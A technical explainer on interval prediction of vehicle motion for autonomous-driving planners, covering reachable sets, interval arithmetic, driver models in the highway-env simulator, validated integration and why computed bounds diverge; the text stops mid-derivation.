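# Interval prediction of vehicle motion in traffic: how guaranteed bounds are computed and where they become too wide

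## Predicting every place a vehicle could be

Interval prediction computes lower and upper bounds on the positions and speeds that vehicles in traffic can reach over the next few seconds. It is mainly used in planning, where the vehicle doing the planning, called the ego vehicle, has to choose a manoeuvre without knowing how the people around it will drive. Its sensors can measure a neighbouring car's position and speed, but not how hard the driver brakes for a slower car or how much room the driver likes to keep.

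A planner can ignore the difficulty by picking one plausible model of each driver and treating the path it predicts as certain. Leurent's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2020), showed that this can cause crashes at a simulated roundabout. If the planner is rewarded for driving fast without colliding, the best plan against a known model passes very close to other cars, because leaving more room takes longer. Prediction errors of less than half a metre were enough to cause a crash. A designer could add a penalty for driving close, but Leurent objects that someone would have to tune it for every possible location and speed of the nearby vehicles, and that the tuning would not carry over to other situations.

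An interval predictor starts from bounds on the vehicles' present states and on the parameters of their controllers, the rules that turn what a driver or computer observes into acceleration and steering. It then computes lower and upper bounds on the vehicles' future states.

### Boxes and reachable sets

An interval is all numbers between a lower and an upper bound. A box is one interval for each state variable, for example a position between 46 and 50 m together with a speed between 23 and 25 m/s. The reachable set at time $t$ is every state the system can be in at that moment. For a system $\dot{x} = f(x, w)$ with an unknown disturbance $w$, Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, write it as

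$$\mathrm{Reach}_t(\mathcal{X}_0) = \{\, \xi(t, x_0, w) : x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\ w(s) \in \mathcal{W} \text{ for all } s \in [0,t] \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{X}_0$ holds the allowed starting states, $\mathcal{W}$ the allowed disturbances, and $\xi(t, x_0, w)$ is the state that a trajectory from $x_0$ has reached at time $t$. Unknown driver parameters enter in the same way, as quantities that may take any value in a known parameter set.

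For many kinds of system no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether a given state is reachable. Althoff and colleagues therefore survey methods that compute a larger set, an over-approximation, which must contain the reachable one. When the larger set is a box, the requirement is

$$\underline{x}(t) \le x(t) \le \overline{x}(t) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0,$$

read separately for each state variable. This is the inclusion property, and every predictor in the following sections has to satisfy it.

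If a car passes the zero mark at a constant but unknown speed between 23 and 25 m/s, its centre will be between 46 and 50 m two seconds later. A predictor that returned 44 to 52 m would also satisfy the inclusion property. Of that 8 m width, 4 m comes from the unknown speed and the other 4 m is conservatism, the width that the calculation adds to the true reachable set. A better speed sensor would shrink the true reachable set but would not remove the conservatism, which requires a better calculation.

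Even the tightest possible box contains states that no trajectory reaches. A car that is at 46 m after two seconds drove at 23 m/s, so the box's corner at 46 m and 25 m/s is impossible. Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, call this tightest box the interval hull. Its unreachable corners add no width at that instant, but a calculation that restarts from the whole box at the next step includes them, which can make later boxes wider. Engineers accept this because boxes are quick to compute. Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, describe intervals as a particularly simple and therefore fast way to represent a set, but in many cases too wide to be useful.

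### What a box can prove, and what a simulation can

If the boxes of the other cars, enlarged by the size of the cars, stay clear of the space the ego vehicle occupies at every moment of a manoeuvre, then no behaviour within the assumptions ends in a collision. This follows because the true states lie inside the boxes, so there is no need to compute the exact reachable set.

In the example above, suppose the car is 5 m long and the ego vehicle is ahead in the same lane, with its rear bumper at 53 m after two seconds. The front of the following car reaches 52.5 m at most, so the two are apart at that instant. With the looser bound of 52 m for the car's centre, the front could be at 54.5 m, so the sets overlap and the proof fails, although the traffic is just as safe. If the ego vehicle's bumper were at 51 m instead, the sets would also overlap, but a car at 25 m/s really would hit it. A planner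 that has only the looser box cannot distinguish the false alarm from the real danger.

A planner that relies on guaranteed bounds must treat any overlap between its planned motion and the predicted positions of other vehicles as a danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff compare planned motions with all the places other traffic could occupy, and switch to a verified fail-safe controller when no safe action remains. Unnecessarily wide bounds trigger this switch more often. Leurent describes the extreme case, known as the freezing robot problem, in which a vehicle that guards against everything can hardly merge into a highway or cross an intersection.

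An engineer can estimate the reachable set by simulation, drawing values for the unknown parameters, running the model once for each draw, and recording the smallest and largest positions. As Leurent and colleagues note, the result is a subset of the true range. A simulated collision is useful because it shows an actual sequence of events, which an interval box does not. A thousand runs without a collision are much less conclusive. If the dangerous combinations fill one thousandth of the parameter set, a thousand independent uniform draws miss all of them with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent.

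Trying only the extreme values does not solve the problem, because ten drivers with five unknown parameters each have $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) combinations of extremes. Even trying them all could miss the worst case, which may lie between the extremes or require parameters that change over time.

The proof also depends on correct software. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) gives a counterexample for Flow\*, a program that computes such enclosures. For the equation $x' = x^2$ with a starting value between 7/8 and 9/8, Flow\* returned an upper bound that a true trajectory exceeds by about $1.31 \cdot 10^{-7}$. It also reported that a limit was safe, although the same trajectory crosses it. An error this small would not matter on a road, but it violates the guarantee that the program is meant to provide.

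### The vehicle

A predictor needs equations of motion. Leurent's papers use the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and leaves out tyre forces. The state of a car consists of its position $(x, y)$, its forward speed $v$ and its heading $\psi$, the direction in which it points. In the simplified form that Leurent, Efimov and colleagues (2019), in *Interval Prediction for Continuous-Time Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, use, these change as

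$$\dot{x} = v\cos\psi, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot{v} = a, \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{l}\tan\beta .$$

Here $l$ is half the car's length and $a$ is the commanded acceleration. The steering command is the slip angle $\beta$, the angle between the car's heading and the direction its centre of gravity moves.

The experiments run in highway-env, Leurent's open-source driving simulator. The Farama Foundation hosts its documentation, in which *Kinematics* gives a fuller version of the model, with $\cos(\psi+\beta)$ and $\sin(\psi+\beta)$ in the position equations and $\sin\beta$ in place of $\tan\beta$. The difference is small on a straight road and grows when a car steers. At 25 m/s and a slip angle of one degree, the simplified form leaves out a sideways speed of about 0.44 m/s. Bounds computed from the simplified equations contain the trajectories of those equations, but not necessarily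 the motion of a real car. To examine that, engineers check that the model, with its allowed uncertainty, reproduces every recorded behaviour.

### The driver

The other half of the model is the rule by which each driver chooses $a$ and $\beta$. For the acceleration, Leurent and colleagues use a weighted sum of three terms. With the subscript $f$ for the vehicle in front,

$$a = \theta_1 (v_0 - v) + \theta_2 \min(v_f - v,\, 0) + \theta_3 \min\big(x_f - x - (d_0 + vT),\, 0\big).$$

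The $\theta_1$ term pulls the car towards a target speed $v_0$. The $\theta_2$ term makes it brake when the leader is slower, and is zero otherwise. The $\theta_3$ term makes it brake when the gap is shorter than the desired one, which is a fixed distance $d_0$ plus the distance covered in $T$ seconds. All drivers in this model follow the same formula but with different weights, or gains, and the ego vehicle has only a range of possible values for each gain.

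Steering tracks the centre of a lane with lateral position $y_L$ and heading $\psi_L$. The driver turns the distance from the centre into a desired sideways speed, converts that into a desired heading, and then turns towards this heading:

$$\tilde{v}_y = \theta_4 (y_L - y), \qquad \dot{\psi} = \theta_5\left(\psi_L + \sin^{-1}\!\frac{\tilde{v}_y}{v} - \psi\right).$$

In the model, the driver always picks the $\beta$ that produces this turning rate. For small angles the rate is close to $\theta_5(\psi_L - \psi) + \theta_4\theta_5 (y_L - y)/v$, so the parameters affect it mainly through the gain $\theta_5$ and the product $\theta_4\theta_5$. In highway-env, a separate rule determines when a driver changes lane, and these equations then describe the steering towards the new lane.

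Farama's *Behavior* documents the ranges from which highway-env draws the gains of its linear drivers. Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* gives the nominal values and sets the acceleration ranges at plus or minus 50 per cent.

| Gain | What it multiplies | Nominal value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | difference from the target speed | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| $\theta_2$ | speed difference to a slower leader | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
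| $\theta_3$ | missing distance to the leader | 2.0 | 1 to 3 |
| $\theta_5$ | heading error | 5.0 | 4.93 to 5.07 |
| $\theta_4\theta_5$ | distance from lane centre, divided by speed | 8.33 | 6.83 to 9.83 |

The acceleration ranges allow very different braking. Suppose a driver is travelling at 24 m/s, with a target speed of 26 m/s, 69 m behind a leader at 22 m/s. The desired gap in the simulator's linear driver model is 10 m plus 2.5 seconds of travel, which is 70 m here, so the actual gap is 1 m short. Nominal gains give $0.3 \cdot 2 - 0.3 \cdot 2 - 2 \cdot 1 = -2.0$ m/s². The gentlest braking within the ranges is $0.45 \cdot 2 - 0.15 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 1 = -0.4$ m/s², and the hardest is $0.15 \cdot 2 - 0.45 \cdot 2 - 3 \cdot 1 = -3.6$ m/s². Each end of this interval is the exact braking of some permitted driver, so none of the width is due to conservatism.

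The documented ranges do not cover every driver in the same simulator. The class AggressiveVehicle has acceleration gains of about 0.107, 0.036 and 0.5, all below the documented minimum, so bounds built on those ranges may not contain its trajectory. The default driver uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard nonlinear rule from traffic simulation that squares the ratio of desired to actual gap. The linear driver only approximates this rule. The simulator also limits every acceleration to between −6 and 6 m/s². The weighted sum in the linear formula has no such limit, so the formula matches the simulated linear driver only while the sum stays within that range.

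### How uncertainty passes from car to car

When both braking terms are active, multiplying out the acceleration formula gives

$$\dot{v} = -\theta_3\, x + \theta_3\, x_f - (\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3 T)\, v + \theta_2\, v_f + \theta_1 v_0 - \theta_3 d_0 .$$

(The matrix in Leurent's thesis lacks the factor $T$, apparently a misprint.) The follower's equation includes the leader's position and speed, weighted by $\theta_3$ and $\theta_2$ respectively. Uncertainty about the leader therefore widens the bounds on the follower, even if the ego vehicle has measured the follower exactly.

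If the leader's position in the example is uncertain by ±0.5 m and its speed by ±1 m/s, the missing distance is between 0.5 and 1.5 m and the speed difference is between 1 and 3 m/s. The follower's possible acceleration then ranges from $0.15 \cdot 2 - 0.45 \cdot 3 - 3 \cdot 1.5 = -5.55$ to $0.45 \cdot 2 - 0.15 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 0.5 = 0.25$ m/s². The width of this range has increased from 3.2 to 5.8 m/s², and the follower may now be speeding up. If the leader's position and speed can vary independently, the extra width also reflects accelerations that could actually occur. The follower is the leader of the next car back, so the uncertainty in its motion widens that car's bounds as well.

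The ego vehicle can also be a leader, in which case its plan becomes an input to the prediction. Usually, one program predicts the traffic and another then plans around it. Leurent and colleagues criticise this arrangement because it ignores how other drivers react, which leads to overcautious decisions. They instead compute a separate prediction for each candidate plan. In their highway simulations, the bounds on a neighbouring car were narrow while it drove alone, and widened both along and across the road once the ego vehicle cut into its lane.

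Bounding a learned controller is a different problem. Leurent, for instance, also trains a neural network that takes in the states of nearby vehicles and scores a few possible speed commands. The designer knows every weight in the network but has to bound a long nonlinear formula over a whole box of inputs. The formula for the linear driver is short, and the uncertainty is in five numbers.

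## A roundabout planner built from interval arithmetic

The most direct way to compute guaranteed bounds is to keep the equations of the vehicle and its driver, but replace the numbers with intervals and each operation with its interval version. *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (Leurent et al., 2018) describes such a direct predictor for a car that enters a roundabout without knowing the other drivers' gains.

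The planner that uses these predictions has five actions: carry on, move one lane to the left, move one lane to the right, speed up, or slow down. For each candidate plan, the program computes a box for every vehicle at every time step up to a horizon $H$. It scores the plan by the worst states in those boxes and searches for plans with a better score. Leurent and colleagues suggest evolutionary search because the score is hard to differentiate and evolutionary search only needs to compare scores.

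### The interval operations

Ramon Moore defined interval arithmetic in his 1962 doctoral thesis, and it was first used to track rounding errors. The lecture slides of ENS Lyon's *Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2025) list several forerunners, the earliest being Archimedes, who enclosed $\pi$ between 223/71 and 22/7. In every operation, the computed interval must contain every result that numbers from the input intervals can produce.

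For a difference and a reciprocal this gives

$$[\underline a,\overline a]-[\underline b,\overline b]=[\underline a-\overline b,\ \overline a-\underline b],\qquad \frac{1}{[\underline z,\overline z]}=\left[\frac{1}{\overline z},\ \frac{1}{\underline z}\right]\quad\text{for } \underline z>0 .$$

If a leader is between 100 and 101 m along the road and its follower is between 30 and 32 m, subtracting the intervals gives a distance of 68 to 71 m between them. Taking a reciprocal requires a positive interval. The steering equation divides by the speed, so the predictor has no finite bound on a car's turning rate once the lower bound on its speed reaches zero. This can easily happen at a roundabout, where cars stop to give way.

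For the product, Leurent and colleagues split each number into a positive and a negative part, $a^+=\max(a,0)$ and $a^-=\max(-a,0)$, so that $a=a^+-a^-$. Multiplying out $ab$ gives four terms, and bounding each term separately gives

$$\underline{ab}=\underline a^+\underline b^+-\overline a^+\underline b^--\underline a^-\overline b^++\overline a^-\overline b^-,$$

$$\overline{ab}=\overline a^+\overline b^+-\underline a^+\overline b^--\overline a^-\underline b^++\underline a^-\underline b^- .$$

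The formula requires the negative part to be a magnitude. The roundabout paper defines it as the projection onto the negative numbers, which makes it negative or zero, so the formula fails. For $[2,3]\times[-5,-4]$, it would give a lower bound of 15 and an upper bound of 8, although the product lies between −15 and −8. Leurent uses the magnitude in the later thesis, which gives the correct interval.

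Even then the formula can give too wide an interval. For $[-1,2]\times[-3,4]$ it gives $[-10,11]$. The standard definition takes the smallest and largest of the four products of endpoints, which are 3, −4, −6 and 8, so the exact answer is $[-6,8]$. The formula adds −6 and −4 to get its lower bound, although no single pair of numbers produces both. It overestimates only when both intervals have zero in their interior, and it at most doubles the width. In the roundabout predictor, one factor of every product is a gain, a speed or the reciprocal of a speed, so the formula is exact as long as these stay positive.

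### Sine and cosine

The position equations use the cosine and sine of an uncertain heading. The printed rule for the cosine sets the upper bound to 1 if the interval contains 0 and the lower bound to −1 if it contains $\pi$. Otherwise it uses the cosines of the endpoints. The rule for the sine does the same with $\pi/2$ and $-\pi/2$. Each rule therefore accounts for only one of the function's infinitely many peaks and one of its infinitely many troughs.

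For a heading between −3.3 and −3.0 rad, the rule returns the cosine's endpoint values, about $[-0.990,-0.987]$, because neither 0 nor $\pi$ lies in this interval. But the interval contains $-\pi$, where the cosine is −1, so the inclusion property fails. A car driving at 20 m/s with a heading of $-\pi$ would move about 0.2 m further outside its predicted position range every second.

Such headings are common on a roundabout because a circling car passes through all of them. The heading can also grow without limit, because the code in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* adds the turning angle to the heading at each time step without bringing the sum back into a standard range.

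*A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) gives the general rule. A continuous function on a closed interval $[\underline z,\overline z]$ takes its largest and smallest values at an endpoint or at a critical point inside, so it is enough to check these points. For the cosine, the upper bound is 1 if the interval contains $2\pi k$ for any integer $k$, and the lower bound is −1 if it contains $\pi+2\pi k$. For the sine, these points are $\pi/2+2\pi k$ and $-\pi/2+2\pi k$. A program can test whether the interval contains a point $2\pi k$ by checking whether $\lceil \underline z/2\pi\rceil\le\lfloor\overline z/2\pi\rfloor$.

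The shorter printed rule is also safe for intervals narrower than $\pi/2$ if the program first shifts the interval so that its lower end lies in $(-\pi, \pi]$.

The toolbox paper also has an error in its printed formula for the sine, which appears to swap the cases for intervals narrower and wider than $\pi$. On $[0,5]$ the formula gives the endpoint values 0 and −0.96, although the sine takes every value between −1 and 1 there. Anyone who implements these operations should compare them with sampled values before relying on a guarantee.

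### Combining the operations

Harapanahalli and colleagues prove that interval bounds stay guaranteed when a program chains operations, provided the interval version of each operation meets two conditions. Its output must contain every possible result of that operation, and must never shrink when the input interval grows. The final interval then contains every possible result of the whole formula.

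The chain may still be wider than necessary. On the interval $[-1,1]$, the expression $(x+1)^2$ gives $[0,4]$, while the equivalent $x^2+2x+1$ gives $[-1,4]$. The second result is wider because $x$ appears twice in the longer form, and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent. This widening is called the dependency effect. The simplest case is subtracting an interval from itself. ENS Lyon shows that $[1,3]-[1,3]$ is $[-2,2]$, not zero.

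A computer also rounds every result, so a strict implementation has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The 2023 version of the numpy toolbox did not yet do this.

### From a box of states to a range of accelerations

The calculation starts with intervals $[x]$, $[y]$, $[v]$ and $[\psi]$ for each vehicle's position, speed and heading. Leurent and colleagues usually give them zero width, centred on the measured state, so all the uncertainty comes from the gains at first. The predictor then computes intervals for the quantities to which the driver reacts, which the paper calls features:

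$$[\phi_a]=\begin{pmatrix} v_0-[v]\\ \min([v_f]-[v],\,0)\\ \min\big([x_f]-[x]-(d_0+T[v]),\,0\big)\end{pmatrix},\qquad [\phi_b]=\begin{pmatrix}\psi_L-[\psi]\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{[v]}\times(y_L-[y])\end{pmatrix}.$$

The function $\min(\cdot,0)$ never decreases, so its interval version just applies it to both endpoints. Multiplying the features by the intervals for the gains gives the control intervals, which are also the rates of change of speed and heading:

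$$[\dot v]=[\theta_1]\times[\phi_{a,1}]+[\theta_2]\times[\phi_{a,2}]+[\theta_3]\times[\phi_{a,3}],$$

$$[\dot\psi]=[\theta_5]\times[\phi_{b,1}]+[\theta_4\theta_5]\times[\phi_{b,2}] .$$

(The paper writes the steering quantity as $\frac{l}{v}\tan\beta$; to agree with the bicycle model it has to be $\frac{v}{l}\tan\beta$.)

Suppose a driver's speed is between 23 and 25 m/s, the target speed is 26 m/s, and the leader is 71 m ahead at exactly 22 m/s. With a desired gap of 10 m plus 2.5 seconds of travel, the three features are:

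- 1 to 3 m/s below the target speed;
- −3 to −1 m/s relative to the leader;
- −1.5 to 0 m of missing distance.

With the simulator's ranges for the gains, the lower bound on the acceleration is $0.15\cdot1-0.45\cdot3-3\cdot1.5=-5.7$ m/s². The upper bound is $0.45\cdot3-0.15\cdot1-0=1.2$ m/s².

The dependency effect does not widen this range, even though the speed appears in all three features, because each feature falls or stays at zero as the speed rises. A driver at 25 m/s therefore has the lowest value of every feature, and a driver at 23 m/s has the highest. Both ends of the range are accelerations that some permitted driver would choose.

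Each state variable appears only once in the steering equation, so if the predictor treats $\theta_5$ and the product $\theta_4\theta_5$ as independent quantities, its range of turning rates is also exact for the given box.

The predictor is conservative because it lowers the lower speed bound, 23 m/s, at 5.7 m/s², although only a driver at 25 m/s would brake that hard. Repeating this over many steps can make the bounds diverge.

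The steering equation has a separate problem, because it is a linear approximation for small angles. The gains $\theta_5=5.07$ and $\theta_4\theta_5=9.83$ are at the top of the simulator's documented ranges. If a driver with these gains is travelling parallel to the lane at 10 m/s, 2 m from its centre, the linear equation gives a turning rate of 1.97 rad/s, the highest it allows for any driver in those ranges. The original formula with the arcsine gives 2.02 rad/s, which is outside the bound. A strict guarantee for the original driver would need an extra interval for the approximation error.

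### From speed and heading to position

The last step of the predictor computes how fast the position can change:

$$[\dot x]=[v]\times\cos[\psi],\qquad [\dot y]=[v]\times\sin[\psi].$$

For a speed of 20 to 22 m/s and a heading within 0.05 rad (about 3 degrees) of the road's direction, the cosine lies between 0.99875 and 1 and the sine between −0.04998 and 0.04998. The car moves forward at 19.975 to 22 m/s and sideways at up to 1.1 m/s in either direction. If these intervals hold for 2 seconds, the car ends up between 39.95 and 44 m ahead and up to 2.2 m to either side, which gives a box about 4.05 m long and 4.4 m wide.

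Nearly all of the predicted region's length comes from uncertainty in speed, and all of its lateral width comes from uncertainty in heading. Over 2 seconds, three degrees of heading uncertainty have as much effect as 2 m/s of speed uncertainty.

Whether the 4.4 m is conservative depends on the driver. If a car can hold a heading of 0.05 rad for 2 seconds, for example at the start of a lane change, it can reach either side of the box. A lane-keeping driver corrects the heading much sooner. Under the linear steering equation with the simulator's nominal gains, a car that starts in the lane centre at 22 m/s, pointing 0.05 rad to one side, drifts only about 0.15 m before it turns back.

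The direct predictor does not reproduce this correction. In later highway simulations by Leurent and colleagues, its interval soon covered the whole road. According to the thesis, the 2018 work had to divide the parameter set and the state box into smaller pieces and bound each one separately, which delayed the divergence but required heavy computation. Halving the intervals for one car's four state variables and five gains already produces $2^9=512$ pieces.

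### Why a time step can break the guarantee

The equations give rates of change, and a program has to turn them into positions at later times. The simplest way is an Euler step, which multiplies the present rate by the length of the step $h$ and adds the result to the present state:

$$[x](t+h)=[x](t)+h\,[\dot x](t).$$

The rate interval covers every state in the box at time $t$, but the states leave that box during the step, and their rates may then fall outside the interval.

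For instance, suppose a car starts at 0 m with a speed between 20 and 22 m/s and any acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s². An Euler step of half a second puts it between 10 and 11 m. But a car that starts at 22 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² reaches 11.25 m, and one that starts at 20 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² reaches 9.75 m. Both positions are outside the predicted interval.

Shorter steps reduce the error but don't remove it. For a constant acceleration $a$ over a total time $\tau$, the Euler position with step length $h$ is off by $ah\tau/2$. With steps of 0.1 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the error is 0.2 m after two seconds.

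The Farama Foundation's simulator also moves each vehicle by Euler steps, computing the new position, heading and speed from the old values and the length of the step. If a predictor uses the same equations and the same step, its intervals contain the simulated car, apart from rounding. They may not contain a car that moves continuously, but a test in this simulator cannot reveal this error because its cars move in Euler steps too.

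*Sensitivity-based Heuristic for Guaranteed Global Optimization with Nonlinear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019) describes validated integration as combining an ordinary numerical scheme with an interval bound on the truncation error, the distance between the exact and the numerical solution. The method works in two stages.

The first stage finds a box $B$ that contains the state during the whole step. *Computing Flowpipe of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems with Numerical Methods* (2013) obtains it from the integral form of the equation, $x(t)=x_0+\int f(x(s))\,ds$. In interval terms, the method tries a candidate $B$ and enlarges it until

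$$[x_0]+[0,h]\times f(B)\subseteq B .$$

A solution that starts in $[x_0]$ then cannot leave $B$ during the step, because the rates inside $B$ are too small to take it outside. For the car above, the speed interval $[19,23]$ passes the test, since $[20,22]+[0,0.5]\times[-2,2]$ equals $[19,23]$. Using this interval as the rate of change of position gives a position of 9.5 to 11.5 m after half a second, which contains the true range but is 0.5 m wider.

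The second stage tightens the result at the end of the step. It adds an error bound to the Euler step. Here the bound is $\frac{h^2}{2}$ times the range of accelerations, or $0.125\times[-2,2]$ m. This gives $[10,11]+[-0.25,0.25]=[9.75,11.25]$ m, which is the exact range.

Higher-order versions use more derivatives, but the driver's acceleration formula has no derivative at the points where a braking term switches on. A program has to use a lower order at those points or treat the cases with and without the braking term separately.

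*A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (2025) distinguishes end enclosures, which hold at the end of a step, from full enclosures, which hold throughout it, and refines both with short Euler steps. A planner needs both. If it checks only the end of each half-second step, it can miss a collision in between, because a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 m in that time.

Validated bounds can still be too wide to use. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016), a validated solver followed the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Its enclosure widened drastically after 25 time units, and the simulation failed. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) describes Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an error interval. They largely avoid the wrapping effect, the widening that occurs when an upright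 box encloses a tilted or curved set at every step.

### The pessimistic return

Once it has the boxes, the planner needs a score for each plan. In reinforcement learning, the return of a plan $\pi$ is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards weighted less. If the drivers' parameters are $\theta$, the return is

$$R_\theta(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,\pi(s_t)),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of all vehicles at step $t$, $r$ is a reward between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The thesis, for example, gives a reward of 1 for driving at full speed, 0 after a collision and 0.5 otherwise.

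A cautious planner would like to maximise the lowest return over all permitted $\theta$, but this minimum is usually too hard to compute. Leurent and colleagues replace it with the pessimistic return, which assumes the worst state in the predicted box $B_t(\pi)$ at each step:

$$\hat R(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t \min_{s\in B_t(\pi)} r(s,\pi(s)).$$

The pessimistic return is never higher than the return that the plan obtains with any permitted drivers. To prove this, fix one $\theta$. By the inclusion property, the true state $s_t$ lies in $B_t(\pi)$, so the true reward at step $t$ is at least the minimum over the box. Adding these inequalities up to step $H$ gives

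$$R_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ \sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t r(s_t,\pi(s_t))\ \ge\ \hat R(\pi).$$

The first inequality holds because the rewards after step $H$ cannot be negative. Since $\theta$ was arbitrary, the bound also holds for the worst $\theta$. The proof works for boxes of any width as long as they have the inclusion property. It fails if they lack that property, for instance because of an uncorrected Euler step.

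Leurent's thesis gives three reasons why the bound can be loose. Two of them are that the box may be larger than the reachable set, and that the predictor may treat a driver's constant gains as if they could change from moment to moment.

Third, the pessimistic return uses a new worst case at every step. Suppose one type of driver would force the ego vehicle to slow down in the first second, and another type would do so in the next. With the thesis's rewards and no discounting, the return over the two seconds is 1.5 with either driver. The pessimistic return counts a slowdown in both seconds and comes to 1.0, and this difference would remain even if the boxes were perfectly tight.

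A high pessimistic return does not by itself prove that a plan is safe. The planner picks the plan with the best score, even if every plan has a possible collision somewhere in its boxes. A late collision removes only the last few rewards and may hardly lower the total score, so the program still has to check every box for collisions.

### The roundabout tests

Leurent and colleagues compared three planners in a simulated roundabout, over 100 episodes with random starting positions. The interval planner was given the other cars' routes and the set from which the simulator drew their gains, but not the gains themselves. The nominal planner picked one combination of gains at random and planned as if it were correct. The oracle was given the true gains. A separate experiment, with a different planner, dealt with unknown routes.

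| Planner | Lowest return | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 9.83 | 10.84 | 0.16 |
| Interval planner | 7.88 | 10.73 | 0.61 |
| Nominal planner | 1.99 | 9.95 | 2.38 |

The interval planner's lowest return was almost four times the nominal planner's, and its mean return was 0.78 higher, so caution did not lower the average in this test. If the episodes are independent, the difference in means is about three times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval planner's mean was 0.11 below the oracle's, a difference of less than two standard errors.

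The lowest returns need more care because each comes from a single episode. If the episodes are independent draws, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of episodes would have a return below 7.88. This statistical bound applies to the simulated roundabouts and is much weaker than a guarantee for every permitted driver. A return of 1.99 is consistent with an early collision, but the paper reports no collision counts.

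The simulator also drew the gains from the set the interval planner assumed, so the result gives no information about drivers whose gains fall outside it.

The returns also don't measure how tight the bounds were. The planner chooses among five actions, so quite different boxes can lead to the same choice. If the gap in the traffic is large, a box twice as wide as necessary may still fit into it without lowering the return. Frequent replanning also hides wide bounds. In the thesis, the vehicle makes a new decision every second, and if each prediction restarts from a measured state, the widest boxes at the end of the horizon may never affect what the car does.

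A planner can also earn a high return with bounds that are too narrow. The nominal planner in effect uses boxes of zero width around one guessed model. These boxes violate the inclusion property whenever the guess is wrong, yet the planner's mean return was 93 per cent of the interval planner's.

To measure tightness, one would fix a plan, simulate many drivers from the parameter set, and compare their positions with the predicted box at each time. A single simulated car outside the box would disprove the inclusion property. The ratio of the box's width to the spread of the simulated positions would give an upper estimate of the conservatism, since a finite sample may miss the extremes. The roundabout paper reports neither this ratio nor the number of simulated cars outside the box.

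## Why bounds can diverge when the vehicle is stable

For a single driver on an empty road, the true range of speeds has a simple formula, so one can measure exactly how much width the direct predictor adds. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its driver wants to reach 25 m/s. With no leader, only the first term of the acceleration formula is active:

$$\dot v=\theta\,(25-v),\qquad \theta\in[0.15,\ 0.45]\ \text{per second}.$$

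Farama documents this range for the simulator's linear drivers. For any gain in this range, the speed converges to 25 m/s. The system is stable, meaning that deviations from the target die out over time, but the direct predictor's bounds on the speed move apart without limit.

### A car approaching its target speed

With a constant gain, the speed is $v(t)=25-5e^{-\theta t}$. After 4 seconds, a driver with the lowest gain has reached $25-5e^{-0.6}$, or 22.3 m/s, and a driver with the highest gain has reached $25-5e^{-1.8}$, or 24.2 m/s. All other permitted drivers are in between, even if their gain changes along the way, because only the average gain over the 4 seconds affects the final speed.

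The direct predictor multiplies the interval for the gain by the interval for the missing speed, $[25-\overline v,\ 25-\underline v]$. At first both ends of the second interval are positive, so the smallest and largest products are

$$\dot{\underline v}=0.15\,(25-\overline v),\qquad \dot{\overline v}=0.45\,(25-\underline v).$$

Both bounds rise, the upper one three times as fast at the start. It reaches 25 m/s after 2.53 seconds, when the lower bound is at 20.9 m/s. From then on $25-\overline v$ is negative, and the smallest product combines it with the largest gain instead of the smallest. The first equation becomes

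$$\dot{\underline v}=0.45\,(25-\overline v)<0,$$

and the lower bound starts to fall. The upper bound keeps rising because $25-\underline v$ is still positive. There is no further change of sign, since the lower bound never reaches 25 m/s. Subtracting the two equations shows that the width now grows like $e^{0.45t}$.

| Time | True speeds (m/s) | Direct predictor (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 21.3 to 23.0 | 20.9 to 24.0 |
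| 4 s | 22.3 to 24.2 | 20.0 to 27.9 |
| 6 s | 23.0 to 24.7 | 14.9 to 34.3 |
| 8 s | 23.5 to 24.9 | 0.9 to 48.7 |

After 4 seconds the computed band is 7.9 m/s wide, about four times the true width of 1.9 m/s. Shortly after 8 seconds the lower bound reaches zero, and the predictor loses its bound on the turning rate as well.

The error carries over to the position. In 4 seconds the car travels between 85.0 and 90.7 m, but the direct predictor gives 82.5 to 95.9 m. The extra 7.7 m is longer than most cars, so it can cover a gap that the ego vehicle could safely merge into.

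### Why the bounds push each other apart

A car at 24 m/s accelerates less than a car at 20 m/s with the same feedback gain, so the range of speeds narrows. The direct predictor instead moves the lower bound at the small acceleration of the fastest car and the upper bound at the large acceleration of the slowest car. Each bound therefore responds to the opposite bound, and the feedback that stabilises the car makes the bounds diverge.

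The computed bounds can diverge even when the gain is known exactly. If the gain is 0.3 and only the starting speed is slightly uncertain, the true range of speeds shrinks to 30 per cent of its initial width within 4 seconds, while the computed interval grows to 3.3 times its initial width.

This is the dependency effect acting over time. An Euler step of length $h$ gives the new speed as $v+h\theta(25-v)$, in which $v$ appears twice. With a gain of 0.3, a step of one second and a speed between 20 and 22 m/s, interval arithmetic gives

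$$[20,22]+0.3\times[3,5]=[20.9,\ 23.5].$$

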